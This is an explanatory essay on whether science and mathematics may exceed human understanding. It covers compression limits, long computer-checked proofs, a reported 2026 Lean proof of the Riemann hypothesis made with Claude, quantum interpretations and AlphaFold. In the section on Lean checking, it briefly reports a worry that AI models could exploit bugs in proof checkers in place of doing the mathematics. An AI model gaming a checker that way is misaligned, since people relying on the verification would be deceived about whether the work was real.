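The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, in a fixed programming language. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

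Short descriptions are rare, as a simple count shows. There are 2^n strings of n bits (zeros and ones). A program that shortens one of them by more than 10 bits can have at most n − 11 bits itself. The number of programs that short is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1

Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are more than 10 bits shorter than a string of n bits, and each program outputs at most one string. These programs can therefore produce fewer than 1 in 1,024 of the 2^n strings of that length. At 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 strings and at most 1,023 programs of 9 bits or fewer. Changing the programming language would change which strings can be shortened, but not the limit.

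Counting shows that most strings are incompressible, but it doesn't follow that most truths have no short explanation. A typical incompressible string is noise, so it has no hidden pattern for a superintelligence to find. Counting also can't show that a particular set of data has no short description. No program can compute the complexity of every string, and a scientist who hasn't found a shorter description may have missed it.

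**Gödel's speed-up theorem.** In 1936 Kurt Gödel showed that adding axioms to a formal system can make some proofs enormously shorter. Given a consistent system of arithmetic and a suitably stronger one, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, both systems can prove some theorem whose shortest proof has n symbols in the stronger system and more than f(n) symbols in the weaker one.

The following sentence is about Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers: "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols." (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) If such a proof existed, the statement would be false, and checking the proof within Peano arithmetic would also prove the statement's negation, making Peano arithmetic inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true and has no short proof there. It does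 have an extremely long proof there, which checks every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirms that none of them is a proof of the statement. If mathematicians add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the short argument in this paragraph becomes a proof.

The logician Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One is a statement about sequences of branching diagrams called trees. Its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has at least as many symbols as the number written as a tower of 1,000 twos, each the exponent of the one below. The statement has a short proof in a system that can also reason about sets of numbers.

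No machine could write out the long proofs either, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. AI would have an advantage with proofs that are too long for a person and short enough for a computer, but the theorem doesn't establish how many important results have only proofs of that kind. The theorem also gives some hope, because a proof that is unmanageably long in one system may take a page in another. But mathematicians would first have to accept the new axioms, and every such system still has some short theorems whose proofs are all gigantic.

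The physicist Stephen Wolfram developed the idea of **computational irreducibility** in the 1980s and made it central to his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with much less work than going through every step. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 is reducible, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 at once.

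A process that Wolfram calls Rule 30 appears to be irreducible. It starts with a row of white cells that has one black cell in the middle, and it produces new rows by a fixed rule. A new cell is black if exactly one of these was true in the row above:

1. the cell to its left was black;
2. the cell in its own position or the cell to its right was black, or both were.

The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white. Nobody has found a real shortcut for calculating the colour of its millionth cell.

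Rule 30 has a very short program, so even a large pattern it produces has low Kolmogorov complexity. People can know the complete law behind a pattern and still be unable to foresee how the pattern will develop. By de Regt and Dieks's criterion, they would not fully understand the pattern.

But nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible. Even when a process is irreducible, scientists may find shortcuts for answering less detailed questions about it, as they did with temperature. Neither humans nor a superintelligence would have a shortcut for answering the detailed ones.

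### Whether nature resembles a typical string

The formal argument for science beyond human understanding has a gap. It relies on the fact that most strings are incompressible, but that fact comes from counting all possible strings equally, as if every bit were random. Real measurements come from physical processes that have structure, so their regularities need not be like typical strings. A table of Mars's position relative to the Sun every night for ten years would have about 3,650 entries, and six numbers describing the planet's orbit would account for nearly all of them.

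The success of short laws doesn't prove that nature is simple throughout. Scientists look for simple patterns and publish the ones they find, so journals would be full of short laws even if most regularities were too long for anyone to notice.

In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, the economics writer Noah Smith suggests that AI might find and use patterns that are stable but too complex for a person to hold in mind. He describes human science as a search for patterns that people can compress into a simple formula, such as conservation of momentum. His example of a more complex pattern is language, which AI models use fluently although nobody has written down simple laws for it. He thinks there may be similar patterns in biology and materials science, and that AI probably couldn't explain them to us, just as nobody could explain quantum mechanics to a dog.

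Smith's patterns would be compressible, but not enough to fit in a human mind. Suppose a law took a billion bits to state and accounted for a trillion bits of data. It would compress the data a thousandfold, so it would be a real discovery. Written as text, it would fill about 250 books. A person could read them over several years but could never think about the whole law at once.

Language models show that people can build and use something without being able to explain how it works. But a simpler account of them may still be possible, because the methods that train them don't search for the shortest or most readable description. Smith has no example yet of such a pattern in biology or materials science, so his suggestion is still a conjecture. The dog comparison also assumes that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to dogs, which Deutsch would deny.

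### Looking for ideas that researchers would miss

Science could also be beyond people in a weaker sense, because researchers might be able to understand an idea but be unlikely to think of it. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such ideas in research on language models. It searches for combinations of concepts that could plausibly belong in one paper but that no existing group of researchers seems likely to propose.

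Artiles and colleagues used a language model to break the methods of 16,068 conference papers into short statements, and a clustering program to group similar statements into 273 "idea atoms", each a reusable technique or concept. They then trained two models. The coherence model learned which atoms tend to appear together in papers. The availability model learned to match some of the atoms a researcher had used with the rest of that researcher's work, so it could estimate whether a new combination was close to what a group of researchers already did.

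With these models they scored all 3,353,896 possible combinations of three atoms. The ranking formula was

score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

after they had put both quantities on a common scale. At β = 0 the system looks only for plausible combinations, and at β = 1 only for unlikely ones. Artiles and colleagues used β = 0.7 to choose 300 combinations, and a language model wrote each one up as a research idea.

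To test the scores, they rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 combinations. They then checked how many of the 2,424 combinations found in 2025 papers were among its top 10,000:

| Weight on unavailability (β) | 2025 combinations found | Of these, never together in an earlier paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
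| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Random choice would have found about 21 combinations, 12 of them new. The most impressive result, 762 hits or 35.9 times chance, comes from coherence alone, so it shows that the system can recognize plausible research. A moderate weight on unavailability raised the number of new combinations from 29 to 40, or 3.2 times chance, which is some evidence that the second model helps. But human researchers reached all 40 within a year, so the test can't show whether the system also finds good ideas that people would never have reached.

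The system's 300 ideas were more varied than those from ordinary prompting. By a measure that discounts overlap, they amounted to about 225 distinct ideas, compared with 57 when Claude, Anthropic's language model, chose each combination in a separate request. Claude's figure rose to 198 when it chose all 300 in one request, so the way Artiles and colleagues prompted it accounted for much of the gap. Human raters gave the system's ideas and Claude's the same average quality score, 4.03, and gave random combinations 3.75, but these ratings are weak evidence because they cover only ten ideas per method and 40 reviews in total. Tiptree, which makes research-discovery tools, funded the work, and two of its co-founders are among the authors.

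AI systems may also drift back towards familiar topics. When an automated pipeline developed ten of Claude's ideas into research reports, the number centred on interpretability (how neural networks work inside) rose from two to eight. None of the ten ideas from Artiles and colleagues' system drifted this way.

"Unavailable" in this study means unlikely to come from the researchers who wrote the papers, not closed to human minds in McGinn's sense. The system can only recombine concepts that people have already published, so none of its 3.4 million combinations could need a concept that no human has.

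## Mathematical proofs too long for anyone to read

Mathematicians accepted several proofs that nobody could read in full, long before AI wrote any. They have had decades to digest those proofs, whereas the Riemann proof was only about two weeks old in early December 2026. The older proofs are therefore a better guide to how long such a proof remains beyond human understanding.

### Long proofs before AI

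In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They showed that if any map needed a fifth colour, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of 1,834 small arrangements of countries (1,482 in the published version). A computer check that took more than a thousand hours showed that it could not contain any of them, so no such map exists.

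The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko wrote in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that Appel and Haken's proof was not a traditional one. Traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning that a person can read through and check the whole proof. Nobody could do this with the computer's part, so, he argued, anyone who believed the theorem was relying partly on an experiment, the running of a computer program. The philosopher Paul Teller replied a year later that surveyability helps people check a proof but isn't what makes it a proof, so Appel and Haken had changed only how mathematicians check proofs.

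Checking has since become much more reliable. Four mathematicians published a version with 633 arrangements in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant to complete a proof of the whole four-colour theorem, including the calculations. But fifty years after the first proof, the accepted proofs still need a computer. A reader can follow the strategy and learn that every arrangement is ruled out without learning any general reason why.

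People can also write a proof too long for any one person to read. The classification of the finite simple groups lists all the basic units from which finite systems of symmetries are built, roughly as whole numbers are built from primes. About a hundred people proved it, in several hundred articles totaling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, declared it finished in 1983, but one part had a serious gap, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith needed about 1,200 more pages to close it in 2004. Specialists have been writing a shorter version since the 1980s, partly because they fear the knowledge will die with them, and its tenth volume came out in 2023.

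In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges (about 74%). The proof consisted of roughly 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. In response, Hales led a project to write out the whole proof for proof assistants, programs that check each logical step. The project finished in 2014.

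The largest of the older proofs is about whether someone can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825. Their program split the problem into about a trillion cases, ran for two days on 800 processors and produced a proof of 200 terabytes. People understand how the program works and why they can trust it, but nobody knows a reason for the limit of 7,825 beyond the fact that every case fails.

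Mathematicians can disagree about a proof even when it is short enough to read. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers, totaling about 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him and concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that small changes could not repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists elsewhere still don't accept the proof. The dispute involved no computers, and a formal proof could have ended it.

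### What the Riemann hypothesis claims

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have known roughly how fast since the 1890s. One standard formula predicts 37,607,950,281 primes below a trillion, only 38,263 more than the true number, 37,607,912,018. The Riemann hypothesis implies a limit on how large this error can be. The limit is about 1.1 million for primes below a trillion, and it grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

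Bernhard Riemann reached the hypothesis through the zeta function, which adds up a fraction for every whole number:

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. As Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) explains, Leonhard Euler found that multiplying one factor for each prime gives the same total, which is why the function carries information about primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and asked where it equals zero. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. He hypothesized that these other points all have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single line.

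Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero on the line gives a wave that grows like x^0.5. A zero with real part 0.6 would give one that grows like x^0.6, which is a hundred times larger at x = 10^20, ignoring constant factors. According to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), an online database holds more than 103 billion zeros, all on the line. This is good evidence but not a proof, because the next zero could be off the line.

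### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a four-page note saying he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The work ran from 6 October to 16 November. The claimed proof also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

The plan was to carry over a method from a simpler setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. André Weil proved the corresponding hypothesis there in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary argument based on counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most 100 solutions.

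Mathematicians call the number of repeats the multiplicity, and they can find it by differentiating the polynomial. Nobody can differentiate a whole number in the ordinary sense, so the method needed a substitute for differentiation. Alpöge says he had seen two ideas work together in a toy version of the problem and steered the project to the matching situation in the real one. This led him and Claude to chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry, and each lift in the chain imitates one more repeat of a zero.

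Claude then proposed a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, which means about 1,000 successive lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other number theorists. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics. Claude also drew up the timeline in the note. Where Claude was the expert, Alpöge was partly paraphrasing a machine summary that he warned might make no sense.

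Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to post a huge, unreadable write-up, so he released only the Lean code, which consists of 175,187 files. Several news outlets, including The Week in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, gave the proof's length as 250,000 pages. Alpöge has since said this number was a joke, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he apologized for it.

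Only Alpöge has described who did what, and he works for Anthropic, the company that sells Claude. The announcement came days after the company's stock-market debut. The number theorist Andrew Granville criticized the note as unclear and suggested that a fall in the share price might explain its timing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic mathematician claims proof of Riemann hypothesis using AI*. Alpöge says that explanation is false. The proof's validity doesn't depend on this dispute, because anyone with a large enough computer can run the code, but it is much harder to check who did what.

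### How Lean checked the proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a kind of data type and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof is like checking that a program never puts a word where it needs a number. To prove that the square of an even number is even, a mathematician writes the number as 2k, notes that its square is 4k², or 2 × 2k², and stops there. In Lean, the proof must also supply the number 2k², justify the multiplication and apply the definition of "even". Lean rejects the proof if any part has the wrong type.

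A small program called the kernel makes this decision. Authors can use any method to find a proof, including a language model, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. The kernel could have a bug, but, as Hindustan Times explains, programmers have written versions in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out. This time the verdict took a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reprinted in full. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They applied four criteria that a blog on formal mathematics, the Xena Project, had set out eight days before Alpöge's release:

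1. **The statement is right.** Lean confirms only that code proves what it states, so a wrong definition of the zeta function would give a valid proof of some other theorem. Here the statement came from Mathlib. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, and experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled the files without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
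3. **The code proves that statement and not a lookalike.** Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the hypothesis and draws only on Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the raw proof. They worked on an exported copy that contains no runnable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere.

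The fourth criterion had become more demanding during 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner had never seen one do so unless asked. He responded by writing con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof that it cannot accept a false result, assuming that standard set theory is sound. He had just finished it when the Riemann proof came out.

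Outsiders repeated the work. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume the hypothesis itself. One independent checker checked the full proof on his machine in less than 28 minutes. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 17.4 million lines would need about 48,300 hours, or 24 working years of 2,000 hours each.

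### What the checks leave open

Anyone who still doubts the proof must believe that either several independently written programs accepted the same mistake or the experts misread a short statement. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, follows one sceptic who claimed to have found a fatal flaw on the day of the release and attracted a large audience online. Singal reports that the experts' checks have held up.

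None of the four criteria concerns why the hypothesis is true. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two short files state the main theorems and prove them by citing the other 175,185 files. A reader can therefore learn in an afternoon exactly what Alpöge proved and still not know which of the remaining files contain the new ideas and which contain routine work. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was delighted that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it.

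Another researcher, Alessandro Masullo, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the same week. He wrote it without AI, and no computer has checked it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Μαθηματικός έλυσε με το ΑΙ την άλυτη από αιώνες υπόθεση Riemann*. Mathematicians can read the proof but don't know whether it is right, as was the case with every new proof before proof assistants existed.

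The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided what to do. Its rules call for publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. They don't mention AI because the institute wrote them "in a pre-AI era", according to its president, Martin Bridson. He called the announcement historic and expected understanding the proof to take time. The two-year wait was meant to give experts time to find errors. If machines have already checked for errors, the wait could still give people time to find an explanation.

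### From code to explanation

Alpöge predicted that others would simplify the argument massively and "likely immediately", and within five days they had. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists two editions of the rewrite by Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude, and reports that the shorter one passed a full set of checks with six kernels. The same assumption of ten seconds a line gives these reading times:

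| Version | Lines | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17.4 million | 24 working years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | about 300,000 | 5 months |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 76,000 | 5 weeks |

The compact edition proves the same five theorems in less than 0.5% as many lines. Nearly all of the original length was therefore due to how Claude had written the proof, and the figure of 17 million lines is a poor measure of how hard the ideas are. The estimated reading times are also optimistic, because an expert may need a day to understand one dense line.

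Other mathematicians tried to describe the argument in prose. Bartosz Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that specialists understand well. The estimate shows that a weighted sum over the primes stays below roughly √x over long stretches of numbers, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would add a wave that eventually pushed the sum above this bound, so no such zero exists. Since the zeros are symmetric about the line, there are none to the left either.

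Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* explains the idea behind the ceiling, which is that the proof constructs objects that must be both highly divisible and small. A whole number divisible by 1,024 is either zero or at least 1,024 in size, so if a mathematician can show that it is smaller than 1,024, it must be zero. Number theorists have used this kind of argument for more than a century. In the Riemann proof, the objects come out of the enormous chains of theta lifts, which is where human readers get stuck.

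Rubinstein wrote his own guide with the help of three AI systems, posting 164 pages the day after the announcement and 265 pages a day later. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling, but it derives the ceiling from thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Readers have to go back to the Lean code for those proofs.

Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, then published a much shorter account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), on 2 December. She needs the sum only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). She proves that the Riemann hypothesis follows if a certain average over these points stays low enough, because a misplaced zero would still be detectable at those points. She states in her abstract that she doesn't derive the arithmetic bound. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) celebrates the reduction of 17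 million lines to six pages, but the six pages cover the part that specialists already found easy.

srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that a team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević also turned the whole proof into an article, in a few days and with its own AI platform. Slijepčević says this took a large amount of AI and "some understanding" of the relevant mathematics. Root.cz describes two more complete accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which AI also largely wrote and which no independent person has fully reviewed. These lengths are in line with a prediction reported in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, in which Abhishek Saha, a number theorist in London, expected mathematicians to get the proof below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000.

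Mathematicians can have a readable proof and still not understand it. When AI translates a formal proof into English, the kernel no longer catches mistakes, so a plausible but wrong sentence could mislead a reader for weeks. In Terence Tao's list of stages, the proof had reached the write-up, and other mathematicians had yet to digest it. Andrew Sutherland, who had checked the code within hours, told Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians would need years to understand how to apply it.

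Successful extensions of the proof could be a sign that people understand it. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the method to zeta functions of some other number systems. Its code compiles but assumes three theorems from the literature, and someone still has to confirm that the code states them correctly. Even if it does, the extension will be evidence of human understanding only if people, not the company's AI, worked out how to make it.

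### Navier–Stokes and 722 manuscripts

The Riemann hypothesis was the second Clay Institute problem that AI may have solved in 2026. In September, OpenAI said an unreleased model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of fluids such as air and water. Roughly, the question is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed at some point. The institute's official description gives four precise versions, two for each answer, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Anyone relying on a formal proof must therefore first check which version is stated in its code.

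The public argument was mostly about credit. Willison recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and that they had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster then hastily published their results along with a complaint about OpenAI. So at least two people had been pursuing their own approach to the problem, which probably put them in a better position to understand a solution than anyone was with the Riemann proof.

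In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). One expert spending a working week on each would need about 14 years to read them all. Unlike a single long proof, which would leave each reader with only a fragment if divided up, the manuscripts could be shared among 722 experts and read in a week. Finding 722 people with the right knowledge and a free week may be harder, especially if another release follows soon.

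Mathematicians took up some of the manuscripts quickly. Two of them concern the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim that rules out zeros beyond some line further to the right, and one puts that line at 7/8. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) cited both and proved a weaker result, with estimates that work only beyond 599/600. A second proof can still help show which parts of an argument are essential. The Riemann proof superseded both results within weeks.

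### "Not yet" and "never"

Mathematicians took about three months to understand another of Claude's results. In the summer of 2026, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but along the way it showed that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, up from the previous record of slightly more than 5/12. Anthropic says that Claude offered to write a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then worked through it to see how it related to earlier research.

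By November, Ye had written a new proof in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026), building on older papers by Enrico Bombieri and by M. Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have combined their methods to reach the two-thirds result 26 years before Claude did. If so, the result was within human reach and was the sort of idea that Artiles and colleagues' system looks for, one that researchers could understand but had not thought of.

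Claude's August result was short enough for a paper and used tools that specialists knew. The Riemann proof is far longer, and few people know all the fields it combines well, so mathematicians will probably take longer to absorb it, though how much longer is hard to predict. When the August result came out, Scientific American judged the Riemann hypothesis "no closer to being solved", but Alpöge announced his proof three months later.

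The four-colour theorem gives reason to doubt that every long proof can be shortened to a readable size, since its proof still needs a computer after fifty years of effort. The result on colouring whole numbers is more likely never to have a readable proof, because there may be no reason for the limit of 7,825 beyond the trillion failed cases. But nobody has shown that a short proof is impossible even for this result. Checking every possible short proof is infeasible, because an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10^2,000 texts of just 1,000 characters. Harvey Friedman used a theoretical argument to show that his statement about trees has no short proof in Peano arithmetic, but no one has found such an argument for any of the proofs described here.

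## Predictions and designs in natural science that lack an explanation

Natural science has no equivalent of a proof assistant, but scientists will trust a method that keeps predicting experiments correctly, even if they can't say why it works. The explanation may be missing because nobody can follow the model that makes the predictions, because nature doesn't fit any account that people can agree on, or because researchers haven't done the work yet. The reason matters because better tools for inspecting a neural network won't solve a puzzle about electrons.

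### Quantum mechanics

Physicists had accurate predictions without an agreed explanation long before AI. Quantum theory's prediction of the strength of an electron's magnetism agrees with the best measurements to about one part in a trillion. Engineers rely on the theory to design computer chips and medical scanners.

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wavefunction, from which physicists calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. Between measurements, the wavefunction changes smoothly, according to an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926, and it can spread over many places. When physicists measure the particle's position, they always find it in one place. They agree on how to calculate the probabilities but not on what happens to the particle.

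In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers about this and received more than 1,100 replies, mainly from physicists. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, sorts the main interpretations into five groups. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of the same article, gives the share of respondents who favoured each:

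| Interpretation | What its supporters believe | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | A particle has definite properties only when someone measures it | 36% |
| Epistemic | The wavefunction is information about a particle, not a physical thing | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe | 15% |
| Bohmian | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7% |
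| Spontaneous collapse | Wavefunctions collapse by themselves, without a measurement | 4% |

Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct, and the others considered it adequate or useful in some circumstances. Supporters of the same interpretation also disagreed. Among those who favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, 29% said the wavefunction was real and 63% said it was only information about probabilities. When *Nature* asked whether an unobserved electron passes through both of two slits in a screen, 31% of all respondents said yes, 14% said no and 48% called the question meaningless.

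Only about 7% of the people *Nature* contacted replied, so the exact shares may not hold for all physicists. But MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists' Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) also describes wide disagreement among 33 specialists polled at a 2011 conference. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke down the *Nature* results by career stage and found a range of views at every age.

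Physicists largely understand quantum mechanics by de Regt and Dieks's criterion. The theory also isn't epistemically opaque, since a student can check every line of the hydrogen atom calculation. The missing explanation is about nature, and research may or may not supply it. Spontaneous collapse changes Schrödinger's equation, so experiments can test it. 58% of respondents expected experiments to help decide between the approaches. But if two interpretations predict the same result for every possible experiment, even a superintelligence couldn't choose between them by experiment. It might instead find a deeper theory, and three-quarters of respondents thought a more complete theory would one day replace quantum mechanics.

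### How proteins fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. In the early 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein could recover its shape in a test tube, so the order of the amino acids must be enough to determine the shape. Biologists then wanted to predict the shape from the sequence and to explain how the chain folds into it.

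Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that the folding itself is puzzling, because a protein has too many possible shapes to search through. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A chain that tried ten trillion shapes a second would need more than 10^27 years to try them all. Many proteins fold in less than a second, so something must guide the folding.

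In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The organizers of a blind test gave it the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. It typically misplaced the backbone by about a ten-millionth of a millimetre, less than the width of an atom, while the best rival's error was nearly three times as large. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of AlphaFold's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

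AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without tracking how it folds. It compares the protein's amino acid sequence with similar ones from other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with patterns from measured structures to predict the position of every atom. The decades of experiments that supplied those structures cost about $20 billion, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*

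A network could still have learned the physics of folding. Carlos Outeiral and two colleagues tested this in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022). They compared the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs produce with laboratory data on how real proteins fold. The programs captured some information about the real pathways, but less than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length did.

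In 2025, Matthew Masters and two colleagues found a similar weakness in AlphaFold 3 and other programs that predict how a protein binds to a smaller molecule. When they altered the protein's binding pocket so that the molecule should no longer bind there, the programs often placed it there anyway. The programs seem to have relied partly on similar pairs in their training data.

Researchers know more about folding from other work. In 2011 David Shaw's research company used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 small proteins folding and unfolding, atom by atom. Biophysicists also have a general answer to Levinthal. Most partly folded shapes have less energy than unfolded ones, so the chain moves towards its final shape instead of searching at random. They can't yet apply this in detail to most large proteins. The explanation of folding is therefore incomplete because of the present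 state of research, which is a separate problem from the lack of an explanation for how AlphaFold reaches a particular answer, which is due to the model itself.

A protein's shape also doesn't tell biologists everything they want to know about it. Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke University, told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold gives him a head start on the hard work of finding out what a protein does.

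### Inside models of proteins and DNA

Biologists would gain more from these models if they knew what the models had learned. Many now try to find out with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers then look for what the inputs that activate a feature have in common.

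In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford applied the technique to ESM-2, a model that learned to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. In a single layer, they found more than 2,000 features that matched known biological categories, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules, but only a few dozen neurons that did. Some features were also active on proteins that lacked the matching label in the standard database, which suggested that the database was incomplete.

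The Arc Institute and its collaborators examined Evo 2, a model they released in 2025, in a similar way. They had trained it to predict the next letter in trillions of letters of DNA, without labels showing where genes begin and end. It still developed features that marked the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. Another feature marked viral DNA in bacterial genomes, including the short fragments that bacteria store as a record of past infections.

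These findings show that the models rediscovered biology that people already knew. They are weaker evidence about biology that nobody knows, because researchers identify a feature by matching it to an existing category. A feature with no match could be a new idea or noise. In January 2026, the company Goodfire said it had found a possible new sign of Alzheimer's disease, a pattern in the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood, by examining another company's model of that DNA. If independent groups confirm this in more patients, people will have learned something about nature by studying a model's internal workings.

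Even a complete list of features would leave much of the model unexplained. A biologist might know what each of 2,000 features responds to and still not know how the model combines them into a prediction.

### Experiments designed by machine

In 2014, according to Quanta Magazine, Mario Krenn and other doctoral students in Vienna spent months looking for a way to observe a particular quantum state with lasers, crystals, lenses and mirrors. Krenn was stuck, so he wrote a program called Melvin to design experiments by combining these parts in new ways. He left it running overnight, and by morning it had produced a design that his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, liked. The design was asymmetric although the state was symmetric, and Zeilinger suggested that a bias had kept the students from finding it.

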